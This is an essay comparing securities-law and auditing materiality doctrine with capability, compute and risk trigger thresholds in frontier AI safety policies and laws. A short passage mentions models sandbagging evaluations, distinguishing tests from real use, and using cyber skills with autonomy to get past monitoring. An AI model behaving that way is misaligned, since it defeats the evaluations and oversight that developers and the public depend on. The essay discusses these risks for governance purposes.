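# Setting trigger thresholds in frontier AI safety policies: lessons from materiality doctrine

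## What materiality is, and what a trigger threshold in an AI safety policy is

Materiality is the legal and accounting test of whether a fact or an error matters to the people who rely on a company's statements. Companies use it to decide what they must tell investors, auditors to decide which mistakes in the accounts need correcting, and courts to decide whether a misleading statement broke the law.

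A trigger threshold serves a related purpose in artificial intelligence (AI). It is a stated point at which a developer must do something, such as test, report, add safeguards or stop. Most trigger thresholds are in frontier safety policies, where developers of the most capable ("frontier") models publish which dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do when those abilities appear. A few are now in legislation.

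Materiality doctrine and AI trigger thresholds both turn a matter of degree into a yes-or-no decision. A profit figure can be slightly or badly wrong, and a model can help a would-be weapon maker a little or a lot, but the duty to act either applies or does not. American courts and accountants have argued for fifty years about where to set the threshold, while AI developers began doing so in 2023.

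### The test in securities law and in auditing

The US Supreme Court set the legal test for materiality in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and proposed to acquire the rest of the business. The two companies sent shareholders a joint statement asking for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, arguing that the statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and how favourable the terms were.

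The appeals court had held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because companies that feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

The Court also stated the test in a second, equally quoted form. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available. The fact must be one that would have carried real weight in the shareholder's thinking, but it need not have changed the vote. Because the test weighs the fact against everything else the investor has, the same omission can be material in one case and immaterial in another where newspapers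 had already printed the story.

Twelve years later, in Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Court extended the TSC test to securities fraud. Basic Incorporated had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, while it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who sold after the first denial missed the higher price that Combustion later offered, and they sued. The Court rejected the argument that talks become material only when the parties have agreed on price and structure, and it told lower courts to judge uncertain events by both their probability and their magnitude.

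Materiality limits what a company must disclose under an existing duty, but it does not create that duty. As the Court noted in Basic, silence is not misleading unless some other rule imposes a duty to disclose. In an AI safety policy, by contrast, reaching a trigger threshold creates the duty.

Auditors apply the same idea to errors, and the US standard for audits of listed companies repeats the Supreme Court's wording. The auditor first sets a figure for the accounts as a whole, often a small percentage of yearly profit, above which errors would probably matter to a reasonable investor. The auditor then plans the tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, because testing samples can miss errors. The auditor lists all the errors found, except plainly trivial ones, and asks management to correct them, then judges whether any uncorrected errors are material, individually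 or together. This judgment depends on more than size, since a small misstatement that hides a breach of a loan agreement may well be material. If material errors remain, the auditor cannot give the accounts a clean opinion.

### How a frontier safety policy works

Under a frontier safety policy, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have agreed since.

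Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an area of ability most closely only if the harm it could lead to is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

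The next step is to work out which capabilities a model would need to open that route. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities the route requires, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Testing follows, and for this the company adds an earlier "alert threshold", which indicates that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

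The "then" half has two main parts. Security measures protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, limit what users can do with the model.

All three companies have a threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so their wording is easy to compare.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, applies to systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use such weapons, where the weapons could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree is the company's example of a basic background. Anthropic sets out two responses side by side:

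- Its own plan is to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security controls.
- Its recommendation for the whole industry is more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights.

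Anthropic expects to meet the second standard for this threshold but does not guarantee it, and across the policy as a whole it declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The first version of the policy was firmer, committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic says it changed this because a developer pausing alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still commits to delay in some situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to a highly capable model, so its response when a model crosses a threshold now depends partly on what other companies do.

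OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model reaches "High" when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have strong security controls and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model externally. A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

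This text dates from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The levels still applied in September 2026, when OpenAI, in its post *Path to Astra*, rated a model Critical for the first time, for its cybersecurity abilities.

In the previous version of Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by METR, the threshold covered a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The current version, 3.1, keeps a critical level for these weapons and adds a lower "tracked" level for significant but less than severe risks. When a model reaches either, Google DeepMind may release it only after judging that protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For the critical level, it also prepares a safety case,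 a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. When judging whether the risk is acceptable, the company may count the risk added by its own release as low if rival models are equally capable and poorly protected.

Applying any of these thresholds requires deciding how much help is "significant" or "meaningful", or how much harm is "severe". The TSC test likewise requires deciding what is "important". Courts and auditors have long tried to make such words usable, and their record is the main reason to compare the two fields.

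### Four kinds of threshold, and which of them are law

All the examples so far are capability thresholds, but developers and lawmakers have others to choose from. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes four kinds:

- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. It is the most common kind in company policies, because abilities are closer to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk.
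- A compute threshold depends on the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is simple to measure but can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones, so the Forum recommends it only as a first filter.
- A risk threshold depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators set such limits, for instance as a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have accident data and well-understood failures to work from. AI developers have neither.
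- An outcome threshold starts from a catastrophe that the developer wants to rule out and works backwards. Meta, for example, asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to that catastrophe.

Governments have written exact thresholds into law mainly for compute. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 each use a FLOP figure to identify the models whose developers have extra duties.

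Capability thresholds are partly voluntary and partly legally binding. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose those thresholds. Anthropic handles this by keeping separate documents for its legal obligations, and it still describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary.

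In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may also include risk estimates in the definitions. Companies otherwise decide for themselves on risk and outcome thresholds.

Law has mostly followed company practice. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the California and EU laws and for New York's RAISE Act. But *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

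### Shared words, separate literatures

AI policy already uses the language of materiality. Google DeepMind runs "material capability change assessments" to decide whether a new version of a model needs full testing. California's definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk".

Anthropic comes closest to the legal test. It must obtain an outside review of its risk report when the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". Redactions are significant if they remove "information a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in judging the overall risk. This wording is nearly the same as that in TSC, which refers to a shareholder instead of an external safety researcher.

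Anthropic's test, however, also requires the gaps to be so serious that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the company's conclusions. That makes it harder to meet than the test in TSC, where a fact only had to significantly alter the total mix of information. A redaction could meet the Supreme Court's test for materiality without meeting Anthropic's test for outside review. Anthropic's own officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in overseeing the company, decide whether a report meets Anthropic's test.

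Anthropic cites no court case or auditing standard for this wording, and the resemblance may come more from lawyers' drafting habits than from study of the doctrine. The comparison as a whole calls for the same caution because it has to draw on two separate literatures, one by courts, regulators and accountants, and the other by AI developers and the organisations that study them. Most of the links between the two are inferences.

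### Three disputes that both fields share

People have long disagreed about whether materiality should be determined by a number or by judgment. Many auditors start from 5% of pre-tax profit, but in a 1999 bulletin the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned them against relying on a percentage alone. AI developers disagree in a similar way about thresholds. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the other developers. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is still developing.

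Anthropic made its policy more flexible in October 2024 by dropping its prespecified tests and a fixed sixfold safety buffer, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer. A drawback of that flexibility emerged in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out its threshold for AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

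Applying a numerical threshold also requires judgment. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research can depend on a doubling in the rate of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company determined that it had met the threshold, relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

A rule that looks at one item at a time can miss small items that add up. Suppose a company earns $100 million before tax and its auditor sets materiality at 5% of that, or $5 million. Overstatements of $2 million and $4 million are each below the limit, but together they exceed it. An AI developer faces the same problem when it improves a model in many small steps. Google DeepMind compares each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment, so gains since then should count together even if no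 single step looks large.

Abilities in different categories can also combine. OpenAI notes that cyberattack skills combined with long-range autonomy could let a model get past OpenAI's monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A developer that scores each category separately could miss this.

The third dispute is about conduct arranged to stay under the threshold. A manager who knows that the auditor uses a 5% threshold can shift 4% of profit from one year to the next and call the result immaterial. AI developers could, at least in principle, do something similar. They could train a model with slightly less compute than the legal threshold, split an upgrade into steps too small to trigger a new test, or keep a powerful model for internal use. Google DeepMind, for instance, requires its deployment protections against misuse only for external release.

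AI developers face a difficulty that auditors do not, because the model they test may deliberately underperform, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding a testing method that overcomes it or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

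## Deciding what the threshold is for and which mistake costs more

Whoever sets a threshold must first decide what a developer has to do when a model crosses it. If the developer only has to run more tests, a false alarm wastes some staff time and the threshold can be low. If the developer has to stop development, a false alarm could cost billions of dollars, and the developer will reasonably want stronger evidence. In either case, the developer might act when the model has not crossed the threshold or fail to act when it has, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

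### How courts weigh an uncertain event

The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, worked out an approach to uncertain events in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), a case about an unproven mine. In November 1963 the company drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along about 600 feet of it. Five experts on the company's side had never seen or heard of a first hole as good.

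The company kept the result secret while it bought the surrounding land. Meanwhile, several employees who knew about the hole, and people they had allegedly tipped off, raised their combined holdings from 1,135 shares to 8,235. They also bought 12,300 calls, which are options to buy shares at a set price. In April 1964 the company announced a strike of at least 25 million tons of ore.

The Securities and Exchange Commission sued. The trial judge ruled that the result from the first hole was too "remote" to be material, relying on experts who said one drill core does not establish an ore body, much less a mine. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that materiality depends on balancing the probability of an event and its expected magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". The chance of a mine was more than marginal and the mine would be enormous, so the result was material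 about five months before the date the trial judge had chosen.

The duty in this case was easy to meet. The court accepted that the company had a legitimate reason for secrecy, and it required insiders only to stay out of the market until the news was public. If the drill hole had turned out to be worthless, they would have missed a few trades. The judges did not give this light burden as a reason for their decision, but it is consistent with their willingness to act on a modest probability.

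The court also considered the insiders' trading. Some had never before bought call options, or even the company's stock, and the court described their trading as "the only truly objective evidence" of how important the discovery was. Similarly, if a developer rates a model below the threshold but privately restricts its own staff's access to it, an outside reviewer could reasonably give the restriction more weight than the rating.

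In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court applied the same test to merger talks and described the relevant evidence. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the companies' leaders help show how probable a deal is. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price help show its magnitude. Because a merger is such a large event for the target company, talks can be material while a deal is still unlikely, as legal scholar Stephen Choi explains in an encyclopedia entry on *Basic* (2008).

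Choi reads the test as multiplying probability by magnitude and points out that the Court never settled how large the product must be. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million gain has an expected value of $5 million, but the Court gave no figure for deciding whether that is material.

The Supreme Court had already worried about the opposite mistake, burying shareholders in trivial information, in *TSC v. Northway*. But in the same opinion it wrote that doubts about how critical a fact was should be resolved in shareholders' favour, because the rule is preventive and management controls what the proxy statement contains. The Court weighed the harm from each mistake without quantifying either.

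A threshold that every new model crosses could do similar harm in AI. Safety staff would spend their time documenting harmless models, and their colleagues would learn to treat a crossing as routine.

### A rule for when to act

The cutoff that Choi found missing appears once the calculation includes the losses from needless action. The derivation is elementary decision theory and does not come from a court opinion or a safety policy.

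Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the loss from acting needlessly, such as delay, engineering work and refused requests from legitimate users. Let L be the loss from failing to act on a model that has crossed the threshold, minus the loss that acting would have caused.

- If the developer acts, it wastes C whenever the model has not crossed, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C.
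- If the developer waits, it loses L whenever the model has crossed, so the expected cost of waiting is p × L.

Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Solving for p gives the rule:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them costs $200 million and that leaving a dangerous model without them costs $20 billion. Adding safeguards then has the lower expected cost when the chance that the model is dangerous is above $200 million divided by $20.2 billion, or about 1%. If the developer thinks the chance is 5%, waiting has an expected cost of $1 billion and adding safeguards has an expected cost of $190 million. If the chance is 0.5%, the figures are $100 million and $199 million, so waiting is cheaper.

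The cutoff changes a great deal with the response and the harm, as these invented figures show:

| Response and harm | C | L | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards, large harm | $200 million | $20 billion | 1% |
| Extra safeguards, smaller harm | $200 million | $2 billion | 9% |
| Halting development, large harm | $5 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
| Extra safeguards, extreme harm | $200 million | $20 trillion | 0.001% |

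Halting is a much greater burden than adding safeguards, so a single probability cutoff will suit one response and not the other. A developer could add safeguards at a low probability of crossing the capability threshold and halt only at a higher one.

L is easy to overstate. It is the expected loss from leaving a model unprotected, which is usually much less than the cost of the worst catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, and an unprotected model above the threshold has a one-in-ten chance of causing it, L is $20 billion.

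If the potential harm is extreme, a developer would need 99.999% confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability before leaving out the safeguards. No test can give that confidence for a capable model, so every capable model would trigger the safeguards and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them. A developer that believes the harm is this large would do better to apply the safeguards to all its capable models and keep the threshold for more burdensome responses.

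### What a burden of proof implies about costs

An outsider can also use the rule in reverse, to infer from a developer's standard of proof how it weighs the two mistakes. Suppose a policy requires safeguards only once the developer has "determined" that a model has crossed the threshold. The word does not specify a probability. If it means "more likely than not", the cutoff is 50%, which makes sense only if C and L are equal. If it means 90% sure, a needless safeguard must be nine times as bad as a missed danger.

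If safeguards cost $200 million, the 90% standard implies that L is only about $22 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. For a $200 billion catastrophe, L would be as low as $22 million only if an unprotected model past the threshold had about a one in 9,000 chance of causing it. A developer might believe that, but would then find it hard to explain why the threshold marks a severe risk.

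The burden of proof also determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a developer must add safeguards only when tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, an inconclusive test leaves the model without them, and the developer gains by testing lightly. Requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out a crossing gives it a reason to test well, because an inconclusive test then triggers them. The Supreme Court's reason for resolving doubts against management in TSC applies here too, since the developer controls most of the evidence.

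The Court also shifted a burden of proof in Basic. Investors who sue for fraud normally have to prove that they relied on the false statement. The Court let them presume reliance unless the company rebutted it, because they would otherwise have had to prove how they would have acted had they known the truth. That presumption concerned reliance and not materiality, but AI developers face a similar difficulty, because it is hard to prove in advance what a determined attacker would manage to do with a model.

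Anthropic acted on the "cannot rule out" standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, the third of which, ASL-3, combined deployment and security measures. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but the company had started preparing because it expected later models to be more likely to need it.

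Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was past the threshold, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported. It described the step as precautionary and provisional. The measures included restrictions on outbound network traffic, which make it harder to copy the weights out of the company's systems. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a generally less capable model, under the lower ASL-2 standard.

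Acting early made sense in this case because Anthropic could lift the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary, whereas a company cannot get stolen weights back. The decision is weaker support for halting development on the same standard, because C is much higher for halting.

"Cannot rule out" also needs a stated confidence level. Taken literally, it sets the cutoff at zero, because no test can completely exclude an ability. Anthropic had already dropped its prespecified tests by then, which left more of the decision to judgment. Ruling out an ability gets harder as models improve, as Anthropic later found with its threshold for AI research.

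### Stating the acceptable risk directly

A developer could publish its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, instead of leaving outsiders to infer these costs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for doing this through risk thresholds. In one of its examples, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

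Other industries already work this way. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries set two such limits, and between them the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The regulator can therefore demand a more costly response to a larger risk.

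Koessler and colleagues argue mainly that risk thresholds refer to harm itself, while compute and capabilities only stand in for it. With a common unit, such as expected deaths, a company could also hold cyber and biological risks to the same standard. If it sets each capability threshold separately, it may accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. Fixing the limit in advance will also make it harder for the company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

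The main difficulty is measurement, because AI developers lack the accident data that aviation regulators have and must rely mostly on modelling and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on would-be attackers.

A strict limit also gives companies an incentive to underestimate risk, and there is so much uncertainty that a low estimate can look plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

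Better data would not settle how much risk is acceptable. According to one survey, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than expected deaths alone would require. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people but one in 10 million for an accident that kills a hundred, so the permitted probability falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold. By contrast, the C/(C + L) rule treats a 1% chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to losing $200 million for certain. Anyone who shares the Dutch regulators' aversion to large accidents should set the cutoff lower than the rule gives.

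Because of the measurement problem, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and identifies the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Until estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would treat the result as one consideration among several.

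Rough estimates are good enough for some decisions. In the example with a 1% cutoff, if the estimated cost of the safeguards were off by a factor of three in either direction, the cutoff would still fall between about 0.3% and 3%. Waiting for a 50% probability would be a mistake anywhere in that range.

Few developers had published anything of this kind by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the organisation SaferAI, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%.

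None of the twelve companies stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. xAI gave a figure for harm, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm, but neither said what probability of such harm it would accept. Almost every company also scored zero for seeking outside advice or public input on what tolerance to set.

These scores reflect the researchers' judgment of published commitments and may miss stronger practices inside the companies. They also cover Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, before the company rewrote it in 2026. Still, they indicate that an outsider could not have calculated a cutoff from any of the twelve documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no stated tolerance still sets one implicitly through the protections it chooses, and that outsiders find this implicit tolerance hard to scrutinise.

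A developer's cutoff is also likely to be higher than the public would want, because the developer pays most of C while most of L falls on other people. If it expected to bear only 5% of a $20 billion loss, its cutoff would be about 17% instead of 1%. California's fines barely change this, since they are capped at $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators generally have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limits.

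### How far the comparison with materiality holds

Materiality mostly governs disclosure, which is usually a small burden compared with halting a model's development. The doctrine is therefore a better guide to AI triggers for reporting or testing than to triggers for a halt.

The phrase "substantial likelihood" in TSC can also mislead. It refers to the likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would find a fact important, not the probability that an event will occur. In Texas Gulf Sulphur, that probability had only to be more than marginal. A developer that borrowed the phrase as its standard of proof for a dangerous capability would require more certainty than the courts do.

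Mistakes about materiality are also easier to correct than mistakes about AI thresholds. A company can restate its accounts, and a court can award damages or undo a transaction. In Texas Gulf Sulphur, the Second Circuit directed the trial court to cancel stock options that one man had accepted without telling the board what he knew about the drilling. No court could reverse a biological attack, and Stelling and colleagues add that irreversible harm removes the feedback through which other industries gradually became safer. Koessler and colleagues would leave a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

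Courts can later use share prices to check what information was worth. Texas Gulf Sulphur's stock closed at $17⅜ on the day drilling began and was selling at $58¼ by mid-May 1964. Other news also affected the price, but the court at least had a record of how investors responded.

AI developers have nothing similar. If they add safeguards and no attack follows, they cannot easily tell whether the safeguards worked, the model was harmless, or nobody tried.

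Knowing the outcome can distort judgment in both fields. Choi warns that jurors who know a merger went ahead may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. With AI, people could easily make the opposite error, since years without a disaster can make earlier precautions look excessive. Developers can guard against this by recording their probability estimates, and the reasons for them, before they know the outcome.

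Courts have also had many more cases to learn from than AI developers, who have had very few threshold crossings to study. The Supreme Court took up TSC because appeals courts had been applying conflicting standards, and it could compare the results before choosing a standard.

Balancing probability and magnitude still makes sense despite these differences. It matters more when harm is irreversible, because a developer that waits for proof may have no chance to correct the mistake. There is also still good reason to resolve doubts against whoever controls the evidence. The warning about trivial disclosures still applies too, but it matters less when the response is a safeguard that imposes little burden and that the developer can later remove.

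The Supreme Court's choice to leave the cutoff open in Basic is a poor model for AI. Judges could develop the standard over decades of later disputes, even if they made some wrong decisions along the way. When an AI threshold guards against catastrophe, even one wrong decision could be too many, so the developer or regulator needs to set at least a rough cutoff for each response before the first hard case arrives.

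## Choosing what to measure, and against what baseline

A $5 million accounting error matters far more at a corner shop than at an oil company. To judge whether an error is material, an auditor has to compare it with a figure such as the company's annual profit. Trigger thresholds need a baseline too, because whether a model gives a weapon maker "significant" help depends on what that person could have done without it.

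### How auditors set a limit

Auditors in many countries follow ISA 320, *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2010). The auditor chooses a baseline, which accountants call a "benchmark", and takes a percentage of it as a starting point for setting the materiality threshold. The standard gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body.

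The right baseline depends on what readers of the accounts look at. Shareholders tend to watch profit, but if a company is funded entirely by debt, its lenders may care more about its assets. In a small firm whose owner takes most of the profit as salary, the auditor may add the salary back to profit before taking the percentage that sets the materiality threshold.

The American standard leaves even more to the auditor. The PCAOB, which oversees audits of listed companies, issued *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), now numbered AS 2105. The standard requires the auditor to consider the company's earnings and to express the limit as "a specified amount", but it sets no percentage. Using the PCAOB's own data, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements* that auditors' actual limits vary with income, revenue and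 assets rather than simply following the 5% rule.

Suppose a manufacturer has revenue of $1 billion and earns $40 million before tax. The limit is $2 million if set at 5% of profit, but $10 million if set at 1% of revenue. A $6 million overstatement is three times the first limit but well under the second.

The gap depends on the profit margin, which is profit divided by revenue:

revenue-based limit / profit-based limit = (1% × revenue) / (5% × profit) = 0.2 / margin

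The two limits are equal only when the margin is 20%. This manufacturer's margin is 4%, so one limit is five times the other. At a 1% margin, it would be twenty times the other. An auditor could narrow the gap by using a smaller percentage of revenue, but even 0.5% would give a limit of $5 million.

### Why a bad year causes disputes

Now suppose a fire closes one of the manufacturer's plants. Revenue holds up, but repairs cut profit to $4 million.

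| Baseline | Limit in a normal year | Limit in the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of this year's pre-tax profit | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 5% of average profit in the three previous years | $2 million | $2 million |
| 1% of revenue | $10 million | $10 million |

A $1 million error is five times the limit based on this year's profit but half the limit based on average profit. Management will say that the business has not really changed, and that nobody would have cared about the same error a year earlier. An investor could reply that $1 million is a quarter of what the company earned this year, and that the bad year may be the first of several.

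ISA 320 partly supports management's argument. If exceptional circumstances have pushed profit up or down, the auditor may use a "normalized" figure based on past results. Sharp's *Determining materiality in a pandemic* explained to British auditors that the pandemic had made the problem common because many businesses had temporary downturns. Managers can also abuse the argument. When defending errors to the US regulator, they often call the baseline abnormally low, and Acito, Burks and Johnson found 17–26% of those claims suspect.

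Rolls-Royce's 2015 accounts show how much adjusting the profit figure can change an auditor's materiality limit. The company reported a pre-tax profit of £160 million. Its auditor excluded gains and losses on foreign currency and other derivatives, saying that including such volatile items could produce an inappropriate limit. This raised the figure to £1,466 million, and the auditor set the limit at 4.5% of that, or £66 million. The same percentage of reported profit would have given £7.2 million.

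*Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) examined 328 large British companies. Auditors based the materiality threshold on an adjusted profit figure for 49% of them, and in 80% of those cases the adjustment raised the threshold. Some of these increases are innocent, because one-off items are often costs, and leaving out a cost increases profit. But 43% of the adjusted baselines left out items that recur every year, such as interest or depreciation, which are hard to call exceptional.

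Dwyer and colleagues report that Choudhary's team linked higher limits to fewer audit hours, fewer proposed corrections and, in extreme cases, more companies having to restate their accounts. These correlations do not prove that the higher limits caused the restatements.

Dwyer and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the adjusted and the unadjusted baseline and state the amount of anything they exclude. Most auditors did not state that amount. The researchers also doubt that disclosure alone helps much. In an experiment they cite, investors put more money into a company when its auditor disclosed a higher limit, apparently without realising that a higher limit means less checking.

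### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers regulating AI have mostly chosen to measure training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

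California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to a developer that also had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different combination, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's law.

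| Law | Compute threshold | Test of the developer's size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Over $100 million spent in total on training such models |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |

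Which companies California's law should cover is still open to argument. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design choices the state faces as it implements the law, which has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

### What compute tracks well

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. For the most common kind of language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

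training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. The developer knows this months before anyone can test what the model can do.

Compute is also a reasonable guide to ability when developers use similar methods. A model trained with a hundred times more compute than another from the same year will usually be much more capable.

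Compute is also easy to measure. Developers already keep records of their chips and running time because they pay for both, and a regulator can check those records without running a dangerous test.

The threshold also spares small developers. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, far more than a university laboratory or an ordinary start-up could afford. Anthropic likewise recommends trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must provide risk analyses.

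California's revenue test is best understood in the same way. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not whether its model is dangerous. In the earlier calculation, it concerns C, the cost of acting needlessly, not L, the loss from failing to act. The drawback is that a well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few customers would escape the heaviest duties.

### What compute misses

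Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. As an illustration of normal progress, Anthropic's policy supposes a threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of training methods. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take:

- 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below even the European threshold

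A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year. An auditor's materiality threshold has less of this problem because the auditor recalculates it from each year's accounts. The AI Act provides for updating its compute threshold as technology changes, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

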